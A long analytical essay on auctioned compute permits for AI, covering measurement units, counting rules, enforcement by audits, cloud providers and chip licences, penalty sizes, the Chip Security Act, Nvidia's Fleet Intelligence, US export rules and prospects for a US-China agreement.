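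Singapore has auctioned the right to own a car since 1990. A certificate normally lasts ten years, and the winners in each vehicle category pay one Singapore dollar more than the highest rejected bid. The government kept control of the number of cars throughout, but prices swung widely. A certificate for a small car cost S$2 at one auction in late 2008 and S$106,000 at one in October 2023.

Singapore's car permit auction is the best evidence that a government can run a uniform-price permit auction for decades. It is weaker evidence about auctions with large buyers, because most people want only one car. Car permits are also easier to enforce than permits for AI chips would be, because cars have number plates and are hard to drive in secret.

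### Markets in computing time

Permit auctions differ from the markets for computing time that several companies are building. In those markets, buyers pay to use chips or bet on the future price of using them. The total amount of computing is not capped, and higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres. A permit holder would still have to own or rent the chips.

Permit prices and chip rents would be linked, though. At the chip speed and the $2 hourly rent assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs $13.9 million in rent, and a $7 million permit would bring the total to about $21 million. If the hourly rent fell by 50 cents, a developer would save almost $3.5 million and could bid that much more for the permit. A cap that reduced demand for chips could therefore lower rents while making permits more expensive.

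In September 2025 Salmon described a compute auction planned by OneChronos, an exchange company, and Auctionomics, the firm of the spectrum-auction designer Paul Milgrom. Bidders could list combinations they would accept, such as a few hours on new chips or more hours on older ones, and the auction would look for the best overall match. Permits mostly don't need this kind of matching, since one permit for 10^25 FLOP is the same as any other.

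Futures, which let buyers and sellers lock in a price in advance, are another option. CME, a large American exchange operator, planned to launch futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such products, did not approve them in time (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained about the long review, pointing out that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In late October he was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). The review was due to run until 9 November (EconoTimes,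 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*).

The CFTC's concerns are also relevant to permits. Breen's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards* reports that companies often agree rental prices in private deals, and that prices vary with the chip, provider, region and contract. The CFTC also worries that a dominant supplier could influence the published price. A permit regulator would have an easier job in some ways, because it would issue identical permits and could publish the price from each auction. But it would still have to watch for large companies manipulating the price when permits are traded between auctions.

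## How would permits be measured and enforced?

Each permit in the auction example allowed 10^25 FLOP, but a regulator could also count chip-hours, chips or electrical power. The month-long run in the first section used about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, 7.2 million chip-hours, 10,000 chips and 12.5 megawatts of power.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
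| FLOP in a training run | The work that went into one model | Inference, and improvements in algorithms | Chips, hours and share of peak, or model size and amount of data |
| Chip-hours | All use of the chips, for training or inference | How hard the chips worked | Cloud bills or signed on-chip clocks |
| Chips owned | Everything a company could do with its chips | Whether anyone is using them, and for what | Sales records, registries, inspections, location checks |
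| Electrical power | The whole site, including undeclared chips | How much work the chips do per watt | Utility bills or power meters |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares an amount of compute to the distance a car travels. Permits for FLOP or chip-hours limit the distance, while permits for chips limit the number of cars. A permit for 10,000 chips would let its owner use them for 60 month-long runs in five years. If the regulator decided after a year that the cap was too loose, the chips would already be in use.

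Chip-hours are easy to check but imprecise, because they don't measure how much of a chip's peak speed a developer achieves. A newer chip also does more in an hour than an older one, so the regulator would have to weight each model of chip by its rated speed. A cap based on rated speed would still miss some growth in AI capacity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold, a difference of a factor of about 1.8.

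Power is a poor unit for a safety cap because a company could do more computing on the same electricity by buying more efficient chips. It is more useful as a cross-check, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could calculate hours of use from a company's energy consumption and compare the result with its report. But the conversion isn't straightforward. According to Baker and colleagues, it is an open problem to predict the highest share of peak speed a given job could reach on a given cluster, and how much power the job would draw.

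### Deciding which operations count

A permit measured in FLOP needs rules for which computation counts. The European Commission has written such rules for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and their general principle is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts a computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

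Both sets of rules are designed for a threshold on the compute that went into one model, whereas a cap limits the compute everyone uses in a period. The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve a model only through what researchers learn from them. That exemption is reasonable for judging a single model, but under a cap it would leave out much of the capabilities research that Larsen and Dean want to limit.

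Number formats are one of the easier cases. Chips can handle numbers with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The Commission counts an operation the same in every format. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats perform almost equally well. Under this rule, a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 finishes sooner but needs just as many permits, whereas it would need about half as many if permits were for chip-hours.

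Operations in more extreme formats are harder to count. Some experimental models use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token could fall to 0.16 for these models, which would cut the permits needed by 97%. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy saved rather than from a count of operations, so it conflicts with the rule that all operations count equally.

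Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference, because a model attempts a task many times and the developer uses the results to improve it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed 99.8% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the play as well, since the moves depended on the model's state at the time. This is right for a training permit, but it makes enforcement harder. The activity on a chip is much the same whether a model is practising on problems or answering customers, so a scheme that exempts inference needs records of what the answers were for.

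The rules disagree about synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. Suppose a model with 500 billion active weights writes ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the cost is:

2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

Under the Commission's rules, the developer would need a whole permit for this, because discarded samples count too. Erben and colleagues would usually count none of this compute, on the grounds that anyone could reuse the data to train a different model. The Commission also excludes it if the data are publicly accessible, so a developer could avoid needing the permit by publishing the data.

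Under a cap, a company that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further, would need permits for the extra compute. A threshold rule needs a test for when the result counts as a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the limit at one-third of the original training compute for a company that modifies someone else's model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two limits are almost the same for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but for one trained with 10^27, the European rule would let the company add about ten times as much compute as the Californian one before it took on a provider's duties.

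A chip's meter can read higher than the official count when developers repeat computation. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, and the Commission doesn't count the repeats. A normal training step takes about six operations per weight per token. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more, so an accurate meter could read 33% above the official count. The regulator would have to correct the reading or charge developers for the repeated operations.

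Measurement errors that hardly matter for a threshold become expensive when developers pay for every FLOP. At $7 million per permit, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million in permits, and the Commission's 30% error margin amounts to $21 million. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of a hardware-based estimate and one based on the model's size and data. A developer that halved one of the estimates would cut its bill by 29%, and the discrepancy might not look suspicious, since the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when both are made honestly. Charging for the higher estimate would be safer.

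### One project, several runs

Christoph lists splitting work to stay below a threshold as one problem a permit system would face. Developers would have an incentive to split their runs because small runs are exempt. If every FLOP needed a permit, ten small runs would cost as much in permits as one large run with the same total compute, but every university would have to buy permits too.

Suppose the regulator exempts any run below 10^25 FLOP. A developer could divide a 10^26 FLOP project into eleven parts and buy no permits. If the exemption instead covered each company's first 10^25 FLOP in a year, the developer would need nine permits however it divided the work. The regulator would have to add up the compute of companies with the same owner and of partners working on the same model.

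If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute for the largest, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that joining models creates many new abilities. They concede that this rule could let developers hide compute. The Commission would count all ten, or 10^26 FLOP, which seems better for permits because the chips performed all of that computation.

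A limit on the total doesn't help if the earlier training happened outside the scheme. A developer could start from a model trained in a country without a cap and buy permits only for the improvements. To prevent this, the regulator could require permits for the model's earlier training before anyone deployed it.

### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

A limit of 10^25 FLOP allows more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply a run's compute by this efficiency gain to get its "effective compute". If methods have become three times as efficient since a chosen starting date, a run that uses 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

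Estimates of the gain vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), all of about three or four times a year. But *The Price of Progress* measures the falling cost of running models, not of training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

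Direct comparisons between individual models give higher estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found gains of 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and the figure depends on subjective weights for the levels. Still, the relevant question for a threshold is how soon a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more.

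The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, ten times a limit of 10^25.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until an equal model fits under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |
| 10× | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap each year by the annual efficiency gain. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 100 permits would fall to 33 after one year and 11 after two. If the regulator assumed that rate but efficiency actually rose sixfold every year, the effective cap would still double annually.

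A single correction factor also wouldn't suit every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP. It attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scales to one change in model design, the switch to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like this, a schedule of steady cuts will be too strict in some years and too loose in others.

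*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using broad capability tests to adjust the limit. When a model reached a known score with less compute than any earlier model, an expert panel could lower the limit. This seems better than relying on a forecast, though the panel could respond only to models that already existed.

Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because they want it to pick out the leading models and the number above 10^25 is growing quickly. Their projections of that number for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. One option is to set it at a tenth of the largest known run, so that it rises as developers build bigger models. That could work for deciding which models to examine, but a cap meant to hold back dangerous capabilities would have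 to fall over time.

A regulator that expects to tighten the cap could define each permit as 1% of the current year's cap rather than as a fixed number of FLOP. It could then lower the cap without buying permits back. Developers would have to plan around the risk of a cut, which would probably lower their bids.

### One permit from purchase to retirement

Suppose developer C from the auction buys a single permit for 10^25 FLOP. The regulator enters it in a registry with a serial number, an owner and an expiry date. The permit is enough to run 10,000 chips at 40% of peak for almost 29 days. When C has used it, the regulator retires the permit so that nobody can use or sell it again. The three levels of enforcement differ in who measures the use and who can stop it.

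The simplest level relies on company reports and audits. C tells the regulator about the run when it commits its chips. Erben and colleagues put this between a few days and two weeks before the main training begins. After the run, C reports its compute, calculated in two ways, and hands in the permit. An auditor picks some runs at random and compares the reports with power bills, hardware logs and the model's performance. A model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look, though the developer may have found a better algorithm. The bigger weakness is that C supplies most of the evidence. If C uses more compute than its permit allows, the regulator won't find out until after the model exists, and might never find out.

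Cloud providers could supply more independent evidence. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare them to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding. Before renting chips to C, the provider would look up C's permit in the registry. It would deduct chip-hours as C used them, and could end the job when the permit ran out. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use data they mostly collect already to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute involved. Providers can't currently check finer details, such as which data C used, without access to C's code and data.

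The provider would still have to convert chip-hours into FLOP. If it assumed the chips always ran at peak speed, C's permit would last less than 12 days instead of 29. If it assumed 40% of peak speed, a developer that achieved 50% would get a quarter more compute than it had paid for. A regulator could avoid this conversion by selling permits for chip-hours instead of FLOP.

Provider records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. A customer could also spread its work over several providers, so all providers would need to use one registry and check who owns each customer. Another obstacle for the EU is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. American policy is already moving towards this kind of supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*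 describes limits on remote access to chips as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies use compute over time.

At the strictest level, the chips enforce the permit themselves. The regulator converts the permit into signed licences of the kind described earlier, each good for 10^15 clock cycles on one chip. C's permit becomes 42,500 licences, or just over four per chip. A risk multiplier of 1.5 would reduce that to about 28,300. The chips stop when their licences run out, even if no one is monitoring them.

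Trading becomes harder once the regulator has issued the licences, since each works on only one chip. If C wanted to sell half its permit, it would first have to prove that its chips hadn't used the licences for that half. It would be simpler for the regulator to keep the permit in the registry and issue licences a week at a time, so that C could sell any part of the permit not yet issued as licences.

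A flexHEG could count FLOP instead of clock cycles, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could also require regular capability tests during training. These tests might solve a problem in Christoph's scheme by letting the regulator update the risk multiplier during a run instead of guessing it beforehand.

### How large a penalty has to be

If a chip can't block a violation, the regulator has to deter it. For a company that cares only about money, breaking the rules is a bad bet when:

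chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a company can gain $100 million, about the price of 14 permits, by hiding a training run, and has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine must exceed $100 million / 0.2 = $500 million. A fine of $400 million would cost the company only $80 million on average, so cheating would still be profitable. This assumes the company keeps its gain even if caught. If it must also give up the $100 million, the fine needs to exceed only $400 million.

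Better detection reduces the penalty needed. With a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above $200 million is enough, but nobody knows the real chance. Epoch AI thought public cases might capture anywhere from 10% to 80% of chip diversion. If the range for hidden training runs were similar, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion at a 10% chance of detection and $125 million at 80%.

European law gives an idea of how large a fine governments might allow. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A fine of 3% exceeds $500 million only if the company's turnover is above $16.7 billion. A company with a turnover of $2 billion could be fined at most $60 million, which at a 20% chance of detection would deter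 only violations that gain it less than $12 million.

A start-up may be unable to pay a large fine, and its investors might accept the risk of being fined for a chance to lead the industry. Barring it from future auctions or withdrawing its model from the market could be a stronger threat. The Commission can already restrict access to the European market. Christoph proposes escalating penalties, which would also discourage repeated cheating. With a 20% chance of detection each time, a company that hides five runs has a 67% chance of being caught at least once.

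Very large penalties have a drawback too. If honest estimates of compute can differ by a factor of two, a $500 million fine for a miscalculation would frighten careful companies away. When a company makes an honest mistake, the regulator could charge it for the missing permits, and keep the largest fines for hidden runs and false records.

### What could start now

A government could run a chip-hour permit scheme for large training clusters on the evidence available today. Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long, and a developer with its own data centre could keep the same records for auditors. The scheme would need new laws, a shared registry and an exemption for each company's first few million chip-hours. It would not account for differences in how efficiently developers use their chips, so the cap would need a safety margin.

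FLOP permits for the largest runs are also feasible if the regulator can accept errors of tens of percent and trusts companies not to falsify their records in a consistent way. For permits to install chips, the regulator could begin with sales records and inspections, but tracking resold chips would require a better registry than any government has now.

To measure compute use to within a few percent without relying on the developer's word, regulators would need trustworthy meters on the chips. They would also need these meters to enforce separate caps for training and inference if companies had a strong reason to mislabel their work. Enforcing permits by stopping chips automatically requires secure licensing, and a cap shared by rival governments requires evidence that neither side could forge, perhaps from the network taps and re-running described earlier. If these designs depend on new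 chips, they could take most of a decade to become widespread, so a government that wanted a cap sooner would have to start with bills and audits.

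## Which of these tools are in use, and what blocks the rest?

Only the simplest tools have left the research stage. By 9 December 2026, the United States had rules in force on who may buy or rent advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had told some customers to run software that shows where their chips are. Congress was close to requiring location verification for exported chips. Auctioned permits were still proposals.

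| Tool | Status on 9 December 2026 | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Law | Training compute that developers declare | Much of the evidence behind the declaration |
| US conditions on chip sales to China | Export rule since January 2026 | The chip's power, the amount sold, the declared buyer | What the buyer does with the chip |
| US remote-access rule | Export rule since 19 November 2026 | Who rents chips abroad | Hidden customers, and the work itself |
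| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Company policy | Identity, location and condition of a chip | Chips whose owners don't run it |
| Chip Security Act | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes | Whether an exported chip has gone astray | Chips in the United States, and all use |
| Trusted meters, flexHEGs, network taps | Designs and early prototypes | The work itself | Chips outside the scheme |
| Auctioned compute permits | Proposals | Nothing without one of the other tools | |

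### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and Bloomberg reported that it contains the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The Act is not yet law, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report, says Congress is on track to pass all three bills within days, with support from both parties.

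Rehman (2026) quotes the March committee version at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Negotiators may have changed details since, but in that version the Commerce Department has four main tasks:

1. Within a year of the Act becoming law, it must require every advanced chip that a company exports, or transfers within a foreign country, to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.
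2. Within the same year, it must write a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still outside those destinations, or when there is evidence of tampering.
3. Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years in which it may make them compulsory.
4. It may keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it.

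A chip security mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Pings, periodic on-site audits, or a certificate from an American company that keeps control of the chips would all count. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that companies would choose the mechanism, while Rehman believes the Commerce Department would. Who chooses matters a lot, because CSET found only pings and physical inspections good enough, and an exporter with a free choice might prefer to sign certificates.

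Rehman, who has no legal experience, also points out that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date can move chips in before the inspectors arrive.

The original bill set shorter deadlines, giving the department 180 days for the first requirement and making an assessment of stronger mechanisms due after one year. If the Act becomes law this month, the first requirement could now arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. The version the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June also has the one-year deadline.

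Even then, the Act would start with newly exported or resold chips, so its coverage would grow only as these replaced older ones. Chips already smuggled to China would stay outside the scheme.

### The bar on kill switches

The Chip Security Act would bar anyone from interpreting it as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes this clause in *The Chip Security Act*.

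The quoted text is narrower than the explicit ban the group describes. It prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't prevent Nvidia from building one or Congress from requiring one in a later law.

The clause still prevents the department from using the Act to require the region locking that IAPS suggested for chips that stop responding, or the licences that stop a chip when its allowance runs out. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act he now cosponsors includes only the tracking.

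### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been much more positive in private. He said its representatives responded during technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

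Foster is recalling a private conversation that helps his own bill, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other evidence. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and researchers have demonstrated them on H100s. The bill also lets data centres with no internet connection use audits instead, and counting chips in person is not a new method.

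Calling the technology infeasible therefore looks wrong, at least for a basic check, though calling it untested is more reasonable. Trade associations wanted it validated at a global scale before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund considers this a trap, because nobody will deploy the technology globally without a requirement. A smaller test in which skilled attackers try to fool the system would be more useful.

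### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built software that uses a chip's security features and the delay in its communications to estimate which country the chip is in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software grew out of a tool for Nvidia customers who want to monitor thousands of chips at once. It was an optional update when Reuters first reported on it in December 2025.

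The finished tool, Fleet Intelligence, is free. It maps a customer's chips around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers can use the results to prove the identity and location of their chips, and these records are used in BIS audits, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*.

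On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, describes the announcement as a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. It came just before Huang's hearings in Congress.

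Fleet Intelligence is in use on more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but this is a small deployment. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved more than four times as many chips into China by the end of 2025. Coverage will rise as neoclouds install the tool.

The new policy should catch neoclouds like Megaspeed, whose missing chips Nvidia couldn't account for. It would miss a shell company that relabels its servers and disappears, because such a company never runs a cloud. The announced requirement also leaves out universities, ordinary companies and the overseas data centres of American cloud giants. Because the policy is Nvidia's own, Nvidia decides how strictly to apply it and could drop it when political attention moves on. The Chip Security Act would fix this last problem by legally requiring some form of verification, including from Nvidia's competitors.

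### Rules on renting chips

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets remote rental, which location checks can't detect. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Martin adds that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high.

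The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate.

A licensing rule makes the cloud company responsible for knowing its customers, but a customer can hide its identity by using a subsidiary or a reseller. To verify who the customer is, BIS would still need billing records and ownership checks, and neither would show what the customer was computing.

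### Rules on selling chips to China

The United States also allows some sales to China itself. President Trump announced that Nvidia could export the H200, its second-best AI chip at the time, and that the government would collect a 25% fee on the sales, according to The American Bazaar.

The Commerce Department set conditions on selling the chips to China in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment, and the amount sold to China may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers. Buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

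The laboratory can measure how powerful a chip is, and sales records can show how many went to China. The condition on military use is much harder to check. These terms don't require a meter on the chip, so once it is installed, the United States mostly depends on the buyer's word and on intelligence.

The defence bill could also tighten the rules on sales. Its three chip bills target sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, smuggling, and exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The H200 is from an older generation than Blackwell.

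### How close anyone is to permits

The H200 terms are probably the closest thing to a compute permit in current policy. They limit how much computing power one country can buy, and they put a charge on those purchases. But the limit rises whenever American customers buy more, the government sets the charge instead of letting buyers bid, and the policy is meant to preserve an American lead. It doesn't restrict the total amount of AI computing in the world.

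Auctioned compute permits are still only a research proposal. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act by covering the use of chips as well as their export. The published description includes no cap, trading or auction, though a licence to operate would be a useful foundation for them.

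Even groups that want the government to prepare for faster AI progress don't necessarily want permits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 on managing the automation of AI research, none of which is a permit scheme.

### Cost and competition

Servers for a worldwide ping system would add very little to the price of a chip. The higher IAPS estimate is $12.5 million a year, which would be $12.50 per chip per year if spread over a million exported chips. The chips cost around $30,000 each.

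Lost sales are a bigger concern for the seller. At the same price, the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth about $14 billion, and Nvidia is paid for a chip whether or not it later reaches China. Nvidia would lose less than that if smuggling stopped, because some of the buyers would buy legally permitted chips instead. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that the company grew so large partly because it could sell to anyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

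Delay also costs money. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that resells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worried about a whole region being vilified.

Buyers who tire of American rules might turn to Chinese chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warns that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive, and Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes adding measures to the defence bill that could harm the AI chip industry. The CAIS Action Fund thinks verification would have the opposite effect, because if the United States can't track its chips, it has to block sales to whole regions, which pushes countries towards Chinese suppliers. The 2025 bill similarly suggested that better tracking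 could allow larger and faster shipments to partners.

This reply is persuasive only if customers who accept tracking get easier access. So far, the government has added licence requirements for five countries without promising to remove them for anyone. But Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval, so offering easier access in return for tracking could work. According to the CAIS Action Fund, Chinese manufacturers can't yet meet world demand, which gives the United States some time to find out whether it does.

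### Who would do the work?

Much of the new work would fall to BIS, which Avellar describes as short of money. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the Act would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That averages $2 million a year, so companies would presumably have to run most of the verification themselves.

If an investigator costs $200,000 a year, $2 million pays for ten. In the earlier example of a million monitored chips, 10,000 fail to reply in a given week for innocent reasons. Each investigator would have to explain 1,000 of these failures every week, plus any caused by smuggling. Companies could filter out most of the false alarms before reporting them, but BIS would then depend on the sellers' judgement.

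Limited legal authority is another obstacle. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It gives the government no power over a training run in Texas, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Even the remote-access rule may need firmer legal support, because export law mainly concerns goods and technology that cross a border, and a chip rented remotely does not. Nvidia supports efforts in Congress to authorise the rule by statute.

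Permit auctions would also need a new law, perhaps one that doesn't expire. Congress first allowed the Federal Communications Commission to auction radio spectrum in 1993. Those auctions had raised huge sums and had few opponents, but Congress let the authority expire in March 2023 and didn't restore it until July 2025. If the authority to auction compute permits expired, the regulator might have to give them away or issue none.

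### Would China and the United States agree?

A compute cap in one country could move training elsewhere, so the more ambitious schemes depend on an agreement between the United States and China. The writer Dave Friedman doubts that better verification would produce one. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that Plan A treats a shared fear as a bargain that both sides would accept.

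Suppose Washington would sign only if it kept a lead of at least a year, and Beijing only if the lead fell below six months. No deal would satisfy both, even if perfect monitoring of every chip let each side verify the other's compliance. Friedman thinks Plan A has this problem. It gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that protected the American lead would look to China like containment.

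He also thinks the plan assumes both governments have abilities they lack. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States is better at auditing, but private companies own its data centres, courts can block orders, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others would want their own concessions.

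Verification would still require trust, because the two sides would have to agree on the first count of chips, the inspectors, the standard of evidence and who settles disputes. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the core verification work as not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario has nearly all compute accounted for in about three years.

Plan A accepts part of this. Friedman reports that its authors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, slightly lower than the range in Rodriguez and Cox's summary. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman answers that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

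AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a more useful reply, though it isn't addressed to Friedman. It concedes that domestic rules may have to come before international ones. The government could, for example, require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check these shares, and whistleblowers could report cheating. None of this requires new chips or China's consent. The AI Futures Project expects the rules to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal.

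This avoids bargaining with Beijing but still requires Congress to act. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose such rules now with little preparation. That may be true of the auditing, but it is harder to believe of the legislation, given how slowly the much milder Chip Security Act has moved. That bill had a unanimous committee vote and addressed a problem both parties wanted to solve, yet it took 19 months to get near a final vote, and by then the time allowed under its main deadline had doubled.

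Politics can also change abruptly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested they would support managing the pace. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang told senators that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips.

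Plan A relies on a similar but far larger awakening. The recent one is only partly encouraging, because it moved Congress towards tighter controls on China but brought an agreement no closer. The American Bazaar reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American calls for tracking.

Friedman is open to cooperation but would start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other about large projects, giving inspectors limited access to declared civilian data centres, and easing export controls in return for compliance. Each side could withdraw if the other cheated. These steps seem a better place to begin than a global cap, and they would use some of the same technology. They might be too slow if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years, a possibility that worries the letter's signatories.

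### Testbeds and a verifiable data centre

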